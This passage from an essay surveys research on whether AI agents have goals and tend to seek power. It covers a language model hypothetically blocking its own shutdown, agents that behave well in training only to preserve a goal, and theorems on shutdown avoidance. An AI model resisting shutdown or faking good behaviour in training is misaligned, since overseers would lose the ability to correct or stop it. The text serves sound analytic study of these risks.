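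If an agent's goal cannot be separated from its mechanism, it is also harder to argue that the agent will protect its goal. Some writers expect an AI system that wants to keep its goal to behave perfectly in training, because they think training will then change only its skills. Carlsmith tests this with a story about an altruist who has no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers him billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain to reinforce whatever he does whenever he stacks better than expected. The altruist might plan to stack as well as he can, collect the money and give it away. Carlsmith suspects that he would come out loving well-stacked bricks, because his taste for stacking would have grown along with his skill.

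Even a goal that can be separated from the agent's mechanism could change during training. Carlsmith credits Grace with observing that a machine that behaves well in training only so that it can make paperclips later would behave just as well if it wanted to make staples instead. Training then does nothing to keep the goal fixed on paperclips, so an agent can be unable to keep its goal even when it has every reason to.

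Messy agents can still be dangerous, since people are messy and many of them seek power. But Carlsmith says arguments about convergent means require an agent that reasons strategically about how to get what it wants, and he doesn't claim that advanced AI systems will reason this way. He thinks relying on the model of an expected-utility maximiser is one of the likelier ways the whole discussion could have gone wrong.

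### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

If some agents have goals to a greater degree than others, it would help to measure that degree. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no objective measure exists. They criticise two approaches, one based on the agent's behaviour and one based on its internals.

The behavioural approach compares what an agent does with what it would do if it were pursuing some goal. MacDermott and colleagues define a mouse in a maze as directed at cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by supposing it is trying to get cheese. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best route scores highest. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the score mixes up wanting cheese with being able to get it. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it runs, its running can't show whether it wants to be swallowed. They mention a method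 by Everitt and colleagues that deals with part of this problem by first testing what an agent can do and then measuring how far it uses those abilities.

Observers find it hard to say which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. If there is a second mouse, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, an observer must also model one mouse's beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

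Looking inside the agent raises other problems. Two agents can pursue the same goal by entirely different mechanisms, so a method that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. An agent's internal states may also not determine what it is looking for. For example, a mouse that finds cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained two kinds of classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither did better than chance. This result applies only to those classifiers and to raw weights, whereas researchers more often look for goals in a network's activity while it carries out a task.

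Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits an agent. They recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. They are right that evidence seldom picks out a single goal. This matters for prediction, because a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow things will behave differently once a lemon is present. But there are still facts to find. The planner in our maze responds to a change in the value of cheese before it has fetched any more, and the other robot doesn't. That is an objective difference between them, even if we can't say exactly how either one classifies cheese.

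### Counting settings instead of goals

Another approach is to look for regularities that don't require the agent to have a goal. Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to keep their options open under most rearrangements of a reward function, but left learned policies to future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal.

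They consider any procedure that takes a setting, θ, and produces an outcome. The setting could be a utility function, but it needn't be. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the outcome belongs to the set X. The procedure is retargetable from A to B, *n* times over, if there are *n* ways of rearranging the settings that each turn every setting favouring A into one favouring B, and no two of the resulting settings coincide. Every setting that favours A then supplies *n* different settings that favour B. So, within any family of rearranged settings,

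number of θ with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) ≥ *n* × number of θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ)

Another of their Pac-Man examples is a procedure with no beliefs, desires or plans. It reads a number from 1 to 6, steers Pac-Man into a ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise keeps him alive. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns the fatal setting into a safe one, so five settings lead to survival for every one that leads to death. By contrast, a "stubborn" procedure that picks death whatever its setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

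The theorem covers learned agents if we treat the training process as the procedure and the reward function as its setting. Suppose we add nuts to the right-hand arm of our maze and train many robots with cached policies, giving the three foods different rewards each time. If training works, a robot turns left only when cheese has the highest reward. In those cases, swapping cheese's reward with that of grapes or nuts and retraining produces a robot that turns right. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the foods, two produce robots that turn left and four produce robots that turn right, even though none of these robots has a goal separable from its mechanism.

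Once training stops, changing the reward no longer changes what a robot does, just as it doesn't affect the procedure that always picks death. Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the trained policy. Their theorem therefore describes the range of robots that different rewards would produce. It doesn't imply that any one of them will collect a spare battery it has never seen, unless someone shows that training with most rewards produces robots that do.

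Whether a training process is retargetable depends on what behaviour it can produce. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. The first room has a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose an agent trained with rewards for items stays in the first room with the key. Training with the key's and sword's rewards swapped should then produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. But this works only if the learning algorithm explores well enough to find the sword. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards for things outside it could not affect its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power.

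The regularity also depends on what the settings rearrange. Suppose four of the player's five possible first moves in Montezuma's Revenge would be fatal. A procedure that we can retarget among first moves will choose a fatal one under most settings. If we can instead retarget it among final outcomes, it will usually survive, because staying alive makes many more outcomes possible. The same theorem supports both conclusions, so it gives reason to expect survival only from agents that training steers towards outcomes.

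Two limits of the theorems about random goals also apply here. Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and the count depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli grant that they can't yet apply their result to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent sees only in part, which are closer to most agents' real situation. Tarsney says results that rest on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is a convergent means.

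### Goals that training leaves open

Designers choose rewards to get good behaviour, so it would be more useful to know what to expect of an agent that has already behaved well in training. To address this, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were the best available. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level. Rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end are both in the set. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

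Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut itself down or carry on. Say there are three new rooms, and it could stay in any of them indefinitely. Training doesn't determine how much the agent values these rooms or being shut down, so we can shuffle those values and stay within the training-compatible set.

Their model counts the reward for shutdown once, since the agent enters that state once, but counts the reward for a room at every step the agent spends there. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. If the agent can enter a room at its next step and remain there, a reward of *r* per step is worth

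*r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − γ)

which is 10*r* when γ is 0.9. The agent therefore shuts down only if the single reward for doing so is at least ten times the reward for each room. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and any one of the rooms, that room becomes better than shutting down. Each goal that favours shutdown thus yields three that don't, so at least three-quarters of the goals in each shuffled family with a strict preference favour carrying on. With *n* such rooms, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

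Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. For each main assumption, the table gives a case in which it would fail.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | A cached policy has responses to familiar situations and values nothing in the new one |
| Training picks a goal at random from the compatible set | Training favours some goals, such as those that are simple to represent |
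| Rewards are never negative | If every step costs 1 point, shutting down costs 1 and carrying on costs 10 |
| The agent cares enough about the future | If it cares only about the next step, a room loses its advantage |
| It can't get back from the new situation to any state it met in training | It can walk back to a familiar place that it already values |

The first assumption limits how far the result extends Turner and Tadepalli's. Their result didn't require the agent to have a goal, but Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does, and it doesn't cover our second robot. The second assumption is doubtful. An agent that learned to value coins would probably value a new room with a coin in it more than an empty one, so the values it gives unfamiliar states aren't independent of those it gives familiar ones.

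A further condition, which they don't list, is that changing the value of a new state must not change which act was best in training. If the agent could have walked from the training levels into one of the new rooms, a high enough value for that room would have made walking there the best act, and the goal would no longer be compatible with what the agent did. The condition holds if the agent can't move between the new situation and the old ones in either direction.

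The theorem is still informative about agents that do learn goals. Good behaviour in training doesn't rule out goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, and under the theorem's assumptions, most of the goals consistent with that behaviour would do so. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems actually resist shutdown.

### Looking for goals inside trained networks

Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can also change the activations and see whether the network behaves differently. If a network has a separable goal, changing the activations in one place should redirect the goal and leave the network's skills intact.

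In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere in new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two, predictions of whether it would reach the cheese were right 82.4 per cent of the time using just three measurements of distance, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps along the path. A planner whose goal was to reach the cheese would take account of the number of steps but not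 the straight-line distance, which ignores walls.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. They could often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by raising one of 32,768 activations. But moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have tracked cheese in other ways too. It had something like an editable goal, but the goal was spread over several places in the network and competed with a habit of going to the corner.

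Our second robot learned a cached policy from rewards alone, without a model of the maze. This is called model-free learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that it can also produce a planner. The agent in that study learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Probes found plans in the agent's activations that predicted the long-term effects of its moves, and changing these plans changed what it did. The plans and the ability to use extra thinking time appeared at the same stage of training. So we can't tell from the training method whether an agent will plan. Planning doesn't guarantee a separable goal either, because an agent could plan very well for getting boxes onto targets and be unable to plan for anything else.

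Language models are more likely to have replaceable goals, since people give them new tasks in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares to a marked goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. A policy that had only learned to head for one corner would have failed these tests.

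They also trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were blurred, but on average they placed the goal within two squares of its true position. About 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, although the probes make errors of their own, and a wrong map can make a bad move look correct by chance.

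Arghal and colleagues found it harder to change the model's goal through its activations than to read the goal from them. In preliminary experiments, they replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing a single layer at the points where their probes had read the map had no effect. A probe can therefore find information about a goal in a place that doesn't control what the model does.

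Arghal and colleagues' experiments with keys come close to the spare-battery test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When there were two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. A planner whose only aim was to reach the goal would leave a useless key alone unless it was on its way. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it was partly treating the key as our second robot would treat batteries after earning points for them.

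Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success in changing what a model was doing. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose output represented the next task. When they copied these heads' output into a half-written program in another programming language, the model carried out the copied task in that language up to 96 per cent of the time. The copied output therefore represented what to do, and the model could work out how to do it in the new language.

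Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code it has written so far, and works on whatever remains, rather than storing its current task and carrying it forward. To test this, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read in the instructions, while the rest of the model read the original text. The model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. When they altered only the heads' record of progress, it moved on to the predicted task about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they altered randomly chosen heads. They acknowledge that the second result leaves part of the mechanism unexplained.

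In this setting the model has something close to the planner's list, because one can replace the task and keep the programming skill. But a user wrote that list in the prompt. The experiments tested only tasks that people had specified, so they don't show whether any preferences the model acquired in training, like the other model's preference for keys, are as easy to find or replace. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size don't reliably keep to a task when they meet an unexpected obstacle, which is where a planner would have the greatest advantage over a cached policy.

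## Economic regularities in choosers without a separate goal

An agent can obey some of the laws that economists derive from rational choice without having a goal. Gary Becker argued this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), where he replaced the rational consumer with one that buys at random. If such consumers still buy less of a good when its price rises, then seeing buyers do so is not evidence that they are pursuing a goal.

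### Demand without preferences

Suppose a chooser has 12 to spend on coffee and tea, and tea costs 1 a unit. It always spends everything, but divides the money at random, so every point on its budget line is equally likely. When coffee costs 1, it can buy anything from 0 to 12 units of coffee, and on average it buys 6. When coffee costs 2, it can buy at most 6, and on average it buys 3. Average demand falls as the price rises, although the chooser doesn't want coffee or tea.

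Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the points needn't be equally likely. Let *I* be the chooser's income, *p* the price of coffee, and *ᾱ* the average share of income that it spends on coffee. Then

average amount of coffee = *ᾱI* / *p*

which falls as *p* rises. A chooser that spends a quarter of its money on coffee, on average, buys 3 units at a price of 1 and 1.5 at a price of 2. The formula does assume that the average share stays the same when the price changes. If a dearer coffee looked more impressive, and the share rose from a third to three-quarters, the chooser would buy 4 units at the low price and 4.5 at the high one.

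The same formula describes a rational shopper who values a basket by multiplying the amount of coffee by the amount of tea. She spends half her money on each, so she too buys 6 units of coffee at a price of 1 and 3 at a price of 2. An observer who saw only average purchases couldn't tell her from the random chooser.

An individual chooser that picks at random along its budget line, with every point equally likely, has a one in four chance of buying more coffee after the price of coffee doubles. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, simulated such choosers with an income of 100. Of the 14 whose purchases he lists, 4 bought less of a good after its price fell from 2 to 1. But the average across his whole sample rose from 22.7 units to 42.6, fairly close to the 25 and 50 that the formula predicts.

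Part of this change occurs because a higher coffee price makes the buyer poorer. Economists remove this effect by studying compensated demand, in which income rises until the buyer can just afford the old basket at the new prices. Becker showed that average demand still falls. Our chooser's average basket was 6 coffees and 6 teas, which costs 2 × 6 + 6 = 18 once coffee costs 2. With an income of 18, that basket is still on the budget line but no longer at its midpoint. The chooser can now buy from 0 to 9 coffees, so it averages 4.5.

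Becker also considered consumers who buy whatever they bought last time if they can afford it. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, call them inert. Suppose many inert consumers start out spread evenly along the first budget line, and each then receives 18. One who used to buy 4 coffees and 8 teas needs only 16, so he buys the same again. One who used to buy 11 coffees and 1 tea would need 23, so she has to change. So does everyone else who used to buy more than 6 coffees, and none of them can now buy more than 9. If they all bought 9, the average across all the consumers would stay at 6, and if any of them bought fewer, it would fall.

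Becker treated firms in a similar way, according to *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). No firm can run at a loss forever, and a higher price makes more methods of production profitable. Suppose four firms have picked their methods blindly, and their costs per unit are 3, 5, 8 and 12. At a price of 6, two can stay in business, and at a price of 10, three can. Supply therefore rises with the price even if no firm has tried to maximise its profit.

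On this account, budgets and bankruptcy explain the slopes of the curves, and how buyers and sellers make their decisions hardly matters. *Of Microfoundations* concludes that we can't infer people's welfare from market prices, because the same prices could arise among people whose purchases do them no good. Sundstrom (2014) makes a similar point about Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Becker was right if "quite rational" means that compensated demand falls as the price rises, but it doesn't follow that goods go to the people who value them most, since a random chooser who hates coffee will still buy six coffees on average.

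### Traders that bid at random

Becker's consumers respond to prices, but nothing in his model sets those prices, as the economist Israel Kirzner objected in 1962. Kirzner thought that a market reaches the right price only because buyers and sellers learn from failed plans. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer answer him partly with later experiments in which traders acting at random set prices themselves.

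In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in double auctions with programs that made random bids and offers. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. The programs' only constraint was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. The auctions achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, and Gode and Sunder attribute most of this to the auction's structure.

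A small market shows why the rule is so effective. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 7 and 3, and three sellers can supply one at costs of 2, 5 and 9. The total gain is highest when the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, at (10 + 7) − (2 + 5) = 10. Random traders can do worse. If the buyer who values the unit at 3 buys from the cheapest seller, and the buyer who values it at 10 buys from the next cheapest, the gain is only 6, because the remaining pair can't trade. But such mismatches are fairly uncommon, because a buyer who may bid up to 10 will usually outbid one who may not go above 3. Without the rule, the buyer who values the unit at 3 could also buy from the seller whose cost is 9, for a combined loss of 6.

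Gode and Sunder call their rule a budget constraint, but it differs from Becker's. The limit on Becker's chooser is the money it has, whereas the limit on a trading program is what the good is worth to it. The programs don't seek profit, but their designers have ruled out every trade that would leave one of them worse off. The experiment therefore shows that goods can go to the right buyers with very little skill from the traders, once each trader's preferences are built into the bids it can make. It doesn't show that this can happen in a market without preferences.

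### What purchases can reveal

Averages are weak evidence of whether buyers have preferences, so economists also look for contradictions in one buyer's purchases. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B. If she was choosing what she liked best, she likes A at least as much as B. If B would also have left her with money to spare, and her preferences satisfy the weak form of non-satiation, she likes A more than B, because she could have afforded something she liked better than B and still chose A.

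The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this reasoning to longer chains of purchases. Suppose the shopper could have afforded the second basket when she bought the first, the third when she bought the second, and so on. The axiom requires that, at the prices she faced when she bought the last basket, the first cost at least as much as the last.

A violation takes only two purchases. For example, suppose a shopper has 9 to spend on apples and bread, where (4, 1) means 4 apples and 1 loaf.

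| | Prices | Basket bought | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| Tuesday | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 3 left over, so she must like Monday's basket more. By the same reasoning, her purchase on Tuesday means she must like Tuesday's basket more. No utility function with non-satiation fits both purchases. If her choices reflected what she wanted, she would be open to a money pump, like the collector with circular preferences.

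Non-satiation is a premise of this test, so the test cannot establish it. Without it, any set of purchases would be consistent, since a shopper indifferent between all baskets could buy anything.

Passing the test may also mean very little. A chooser with no preferences that picks at random from these two budget lines violates the axiom only if it buys more than 3 apples on Monday and more than 3 loaves on Tuesday. It can afford up to 4.5 of each, so each event has a probability of one third, and the chooser passes eight times out of nine. The coffee example is an even weaker test, because when the price of coffee rises from 1 to 2 and income stays at 12, the chooser can violate the axiom only by buying no coffee at the low price and some at the high one. A serious test needs many budget lines that cross each other. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*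 traces how Becker's random chooser, which he introduced to defend economists' conclusions about markets, became a rival hypothesis in experiments on individual demand.

A random chooser can fail a test that uses crossing budget lines, but a machine with a simple habit can pass every such test. Suppose a machine always spends half its money on each good. It buys 2.25 apples and 4.5 loaves on Monday, and 4.5 apples and 2.25 loaves on Tuesday. The shopper who multiplies amounts would buy the same baskets, so the machine never violates the axiom at any prices, even though it only follows one cached policy and never compares two baskets.

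### Why purchases can't show diminishing value

Besides consistency, economists usually assume that a shopper prefers more of every good and that her utility function is concave. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that ordinary purchase records can't contradict either assumption separately. His theorem, as Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, present it, concerns a finite list of baskets that someone bought at known prices. Three statements about the list are equivalent:

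- Some utility function with non-satiation fits it.
- It satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it.

The surprising step is from the second statement to the third. Number the purchases, and let *xᵢ* be the basket bought at prices *pᵢ*. Write *pᵢ* · *x* for the cost of basket *x* at those prices. Afriat looked for a value *vᵢ* and a positive slope *λᵢ* for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

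*vⱼ* ≤ *vᵢ* + *λᵢ*(*pᵢ* · *xⱼ* − *pᵢ* · *xᵢ*)

If such numbers exist, we can define the utility of any basket *x* as the smallest of the values *vᵢ* + *λᵢ*(*pᵢ* · *x* − *pᵢ* · *xᵢ*).

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, work through an example with three purchases. The formulas below use their utilities multiplied by 8 to remove the fractions, and *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two goods.

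| Prices | Basket bought | Money spent | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | *x* + 2*y* |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 | 4*x* + 4*y* − 12 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 8*x* + 4*y* − 20 |

For the basket (4, 1), the three formulas give 6, 8 and 16, so its utility is 6. At the prices (1, 2), any basket that costs 6 or less has *x* + 2*y* no greater than 6, so its utility can't exceed 6. So (4, 1) was a best buy. The other two rows work the same way.

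This utility function has diminishing marginal value, although we didn't assume this about the buyer. If we hold the second good at 2 units and raise the first from 1 to 4, the utilities are −4, 4, 7 and 8, so the extra units add 8, 3 and 1. The steepest formula is lowest when there is little of the good, and flatter formulas become the lowest as the amount grows.

Fostel and colleagues also explain how to find the numbers. In the simplest case, no two different baskets on the list cost the same at any of the prices. The axiom then guarantees that, for at least one purchase, all the other baskets would have cost more than the buyer spent. In the example this is the third purchase, where the buyer spent 5 and the other baskets would have cost 9 and 6. We set that purchase aside, find numbers for the rest, and add it back with a value low enough and a slope steep enough to satisfy the remaining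 inequalities. Repeating this step works for a list of any length.

So a record of purchases can fit diminishing marginal value even when the buyer's marginal value doesn't diminish. Suppose a collector's utility for *x* grams of gold dust and *y* grams of silver dust is *x*² + *y*², so each gram of a metal is worth more to her than the last. Whatever the prices, she spends all her money on the cheaper metal. But a collector who values every gram equally could make the same purchases, and his utility, *x* + *y*, is concave. No list of the first collector's purchases could therefore show that her marginal value rises. Someone who prefers extremes never buys the mixtures she dislikes, so her purchases don't show how much she dislikes them. The economist Paul Samuelson said in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

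The strong form of non-satiation is just as safe from refutation. If a fourth cup of coffee would make someone ill, she will spend her money on something else, and some increasing utility function will fit whatever she buys. We also shouldn't read much into the particular utilities that the construction produces. Fostel and colleagues point out that if the buyer could never afford any of the other baskets when she bought one, we can choose utilities that rank the baskets in any order.

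These results depend on whether the set of purchases is finite. *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny 2014) gives infinite sets of purchases that satisfy the axiom but that no concave utility function fits. An increasing, quasiconcave utility function still fits them. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two baskets is never worse than both.

Straight budget lines matter too, because choices from fixed menus can reveal a preference for extremes that choices along a straight budget line would not. Suppose a dealer offers our first collector either 12 grams of gold or a box with 7 grams of each metal. She takes the gold, since 144 is more than 98. The next day he offers her 12 grams of silver or the same box, and she takes the silver. No increasing concave function fits both choices. A concave function would value 6 grams of each metal at no less than the average of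 the two options she took, because that bundle is halfway between them. This average must be at least the value of the box, since she chose both options over it. But an increasing function would value the box above 6 grams of each, because the box has more of both metals.

Choices among gambles can test curvature more directly. Polisson and Renou trace the freedom in Afriat's construction to the fact that purchases determine only the order of baskets, so we can choose the gaps between their utilities. Gambles fix those gaps for an agent that maximises expected utility, so if it prefers a coin toss between two prizes to getting their average for certain, its utility function can't be concave. But the test depends on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, because otherwise it may take or refuse gambles for some other reason.

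### Pigeons, rats and capuchins

From the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio tested these ideas on animals, whose wages and prices they could control completely. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes an experiment in which four pigeons worked for food. Once each bird had settled into a routine, the experimenters gave it half its usual food free, spread over the session, and halved the rate at which it could earn more.

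Suppose a bird had been making 4,000 pecks for 100 servings. After the change it received 50 servings free and earned one for every 80 pecks instead of every 40:

| Pecks | Servings before | Servings after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 75 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 150 | 125 |

The bird could still choose its old combination of work and food. A bird that wanted to make 6,000 pecks for 125 servings could have done better before the change, when the same work earned 150. A consistent bird should therefore work no more than it used to, and may well work less. All four birds chose points on the new budget line that were consistent with their earlier choices. Kagel and Battalio repeated the test at four different starting wages and got the same result at all but the highest. At that wage, either the birds' behaviour was unstable or the high wage had changed their preferences. Sorting this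 out was slow because each data point in that range took at least three months.

Becker's argument explains shoppers more easily than pigeons. A price rise reduces the most that a random chooser can buy of a good, but a bird has the same number of hours before and after its wage changes. If it divided them at random, it would do the same amount of work on average in both conditions, and an inert bird would carry on as before, since it could. So if a bird settles on less work, something in it must respond to the rewards. A cached policy would be enough, without any goal for the bird to consult, if free food made the bird less hungry and a lower wage gave it fewer rewards to reinforce pecking.

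Other results from animals can be explained by even simpler behaviour. Kagel and Battalio show that a rat working for alcohol drank less when each drink required more lever presses. But a rat that made 1,000 presses in every session would also drink less, getting 100 drinks at 10 presses each and 50 at 20. They also report a study by Allison, Miller and Wozny in which rats had to make 5 presses for 5 licks at a water tube, 10 for 10, or 20 for 20. When the tube was close to the lever, the rats pressed about as much in all three conditions. Economists predict this because each lick required one press in every condition, but a rat that pressed at a constant rate would do the same.

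Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, in *Demand curves for animal consumers*, found that animals' compensated and uncompensated demand both fell as prices rose. The animals tended to treat essential goods as complements, buying less of one when the price of the other rose. Inessential goods were either unrelated or substitutes. A chooser that always spent the same share of its budget on each good wouldn't show this pattern, because a change in one good's price wouldn't affect how much it bought of the other. So the animals' purchases depended on what the goods did for them, though again that could come from learned responses to hunger and thirst.

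Kagel and Battalio didn't claim that the animals calculated. They said that to distinguish calculation from behaviour that only looks like it, researchers must find a prediction that holds for one and fails for the other, and they knew of no attempts to do so. Adams and Dickinson's outcome-devaluation experiments, published a year later, were such a test, whereas Kagel and Battalio's birds had plenty of time to learn from each new wage.

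In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal tokens for food, then tested how they responded to prices and gambles. When one food became cheaper and the experimenters adjusted the number of tokens to compensate, the monkeys bought more of it, as consumer theory predicts.

In one of the gambles, a monkey could trade with either of two experimenters. One showed it a single piece of apple and half the time added another. The other showed it two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave an even chance of one piece or two, but the monkeys chose the first experimenter about seven times in ten. No utility function for pieces of apple can explain this, because the two gambles have the same expected utility. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos concluded that capuchins, like people, dislike losses relative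 to what they expect. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2008), in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, argued that differences in how long the monkeys waited for their food could explain the results. On either account, the way the apple arrived affected the choice. A goal that included how the apple arrived could produce this preference, but so could a habit of approaching whoever had handed over food soonest.

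### Language models

Researchers can give language models such tests in words, without months of training on each wage. In an early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced many times. They asked the model to divide a budget 25 times in each of four settings: between risky assets, between earlier and later payments, between itself and another person, and between foods.

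They scored the answers with an index based on Afriat's work, which measures how much a buyer's budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1. In the example with apples and bread, each rejected basket cost 6 out of a budget of 9. The contradiction disappears if only baskets costing less than two-thirds of the budget count as affordable, so the shopper scores about 0.67.

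GPT's choices were largely consistent in all four settings, and it scored higher than human participants did. Its scores stayed high when the researchers varied the randomness of its answers or asked it to answer as a person of a particular age or sex, but they changed with the wording of the choices. This counts against the idea that the model was pursuing a goal about money or food, since a new wording doesn't change what the money buys. The high scores don't establish such a goal either, because a rule such as "spend half on each" also scores 1. Establishing one would also require evidence that the model's spending moves with prices in a way that no simple rule of division would produce.

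Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a much wider range of outcomes. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to every outcome. More capable models gave more coherent answers and had fewer circular preferences. Their preferences between lotteries also matched the lotteries' expected utilities more closely. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow.

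This is harder to explain by a rule of thumb than consistent shopping is. A model can't rank hundreds of varied outcomes coherently by always dividing something in half, and to value a lottery properly it has to combine the prizes with their probabilities. But a stable ranking of answers isn't enough to show a goal, because a model that had learned from its training text which outcomes people usually call better could give coherent answers without trying to bring any of those outcomes about. The utilities fitted to its answers would describe what it had learned about people's opinions, much as Afriat's construction describes a list of purchases.

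The method can also make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. A model that must choose one of two outcomes can't say it is indifferent, and a small bias towards one kind of phrase may look like a difference in value. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how stable language models' stated preferences are on cultural questions. The answers varied considerably with the format of the questions, and a model's answers on some topics poorly predicted its answers on others. Asking each question in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes a bias towards the first option but not these other effects.

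Varying the wording and the consequences separately would give stronger evidence of a goal. Suppose a model is buying supplies for a task and learns halfway through that one of them no longer works. If it has a goal that the supplies serve, it should stop buying that item at once, even at a price it used to accept. It should also carry on as before if an item is only renamed. A model that had only learned how sensible shoppers talk about prices might get both cases wrong and still satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference every time.

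## Self-preservation and resource-seeking in trained language models

Suppose a language model is working through a list of maths problems when a message warns that its computer will shut down before it can finish. The model blocks the shutdown and carries on. Omohundro's chess robot would do the same, because it can't win games when it is off. But a language model first learns to predict human text and then goes through training that rewards some answers over others, so it might block the shutdown for different reasons.

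| Explanation | Why the model blocks the shutdown | What should make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | It works out that it can't finish the problems once it is off | Letting it finish first |
| Imitation of text | Machines in stories often resist being switched off | Giving the same facts in words that don't recall such stories |
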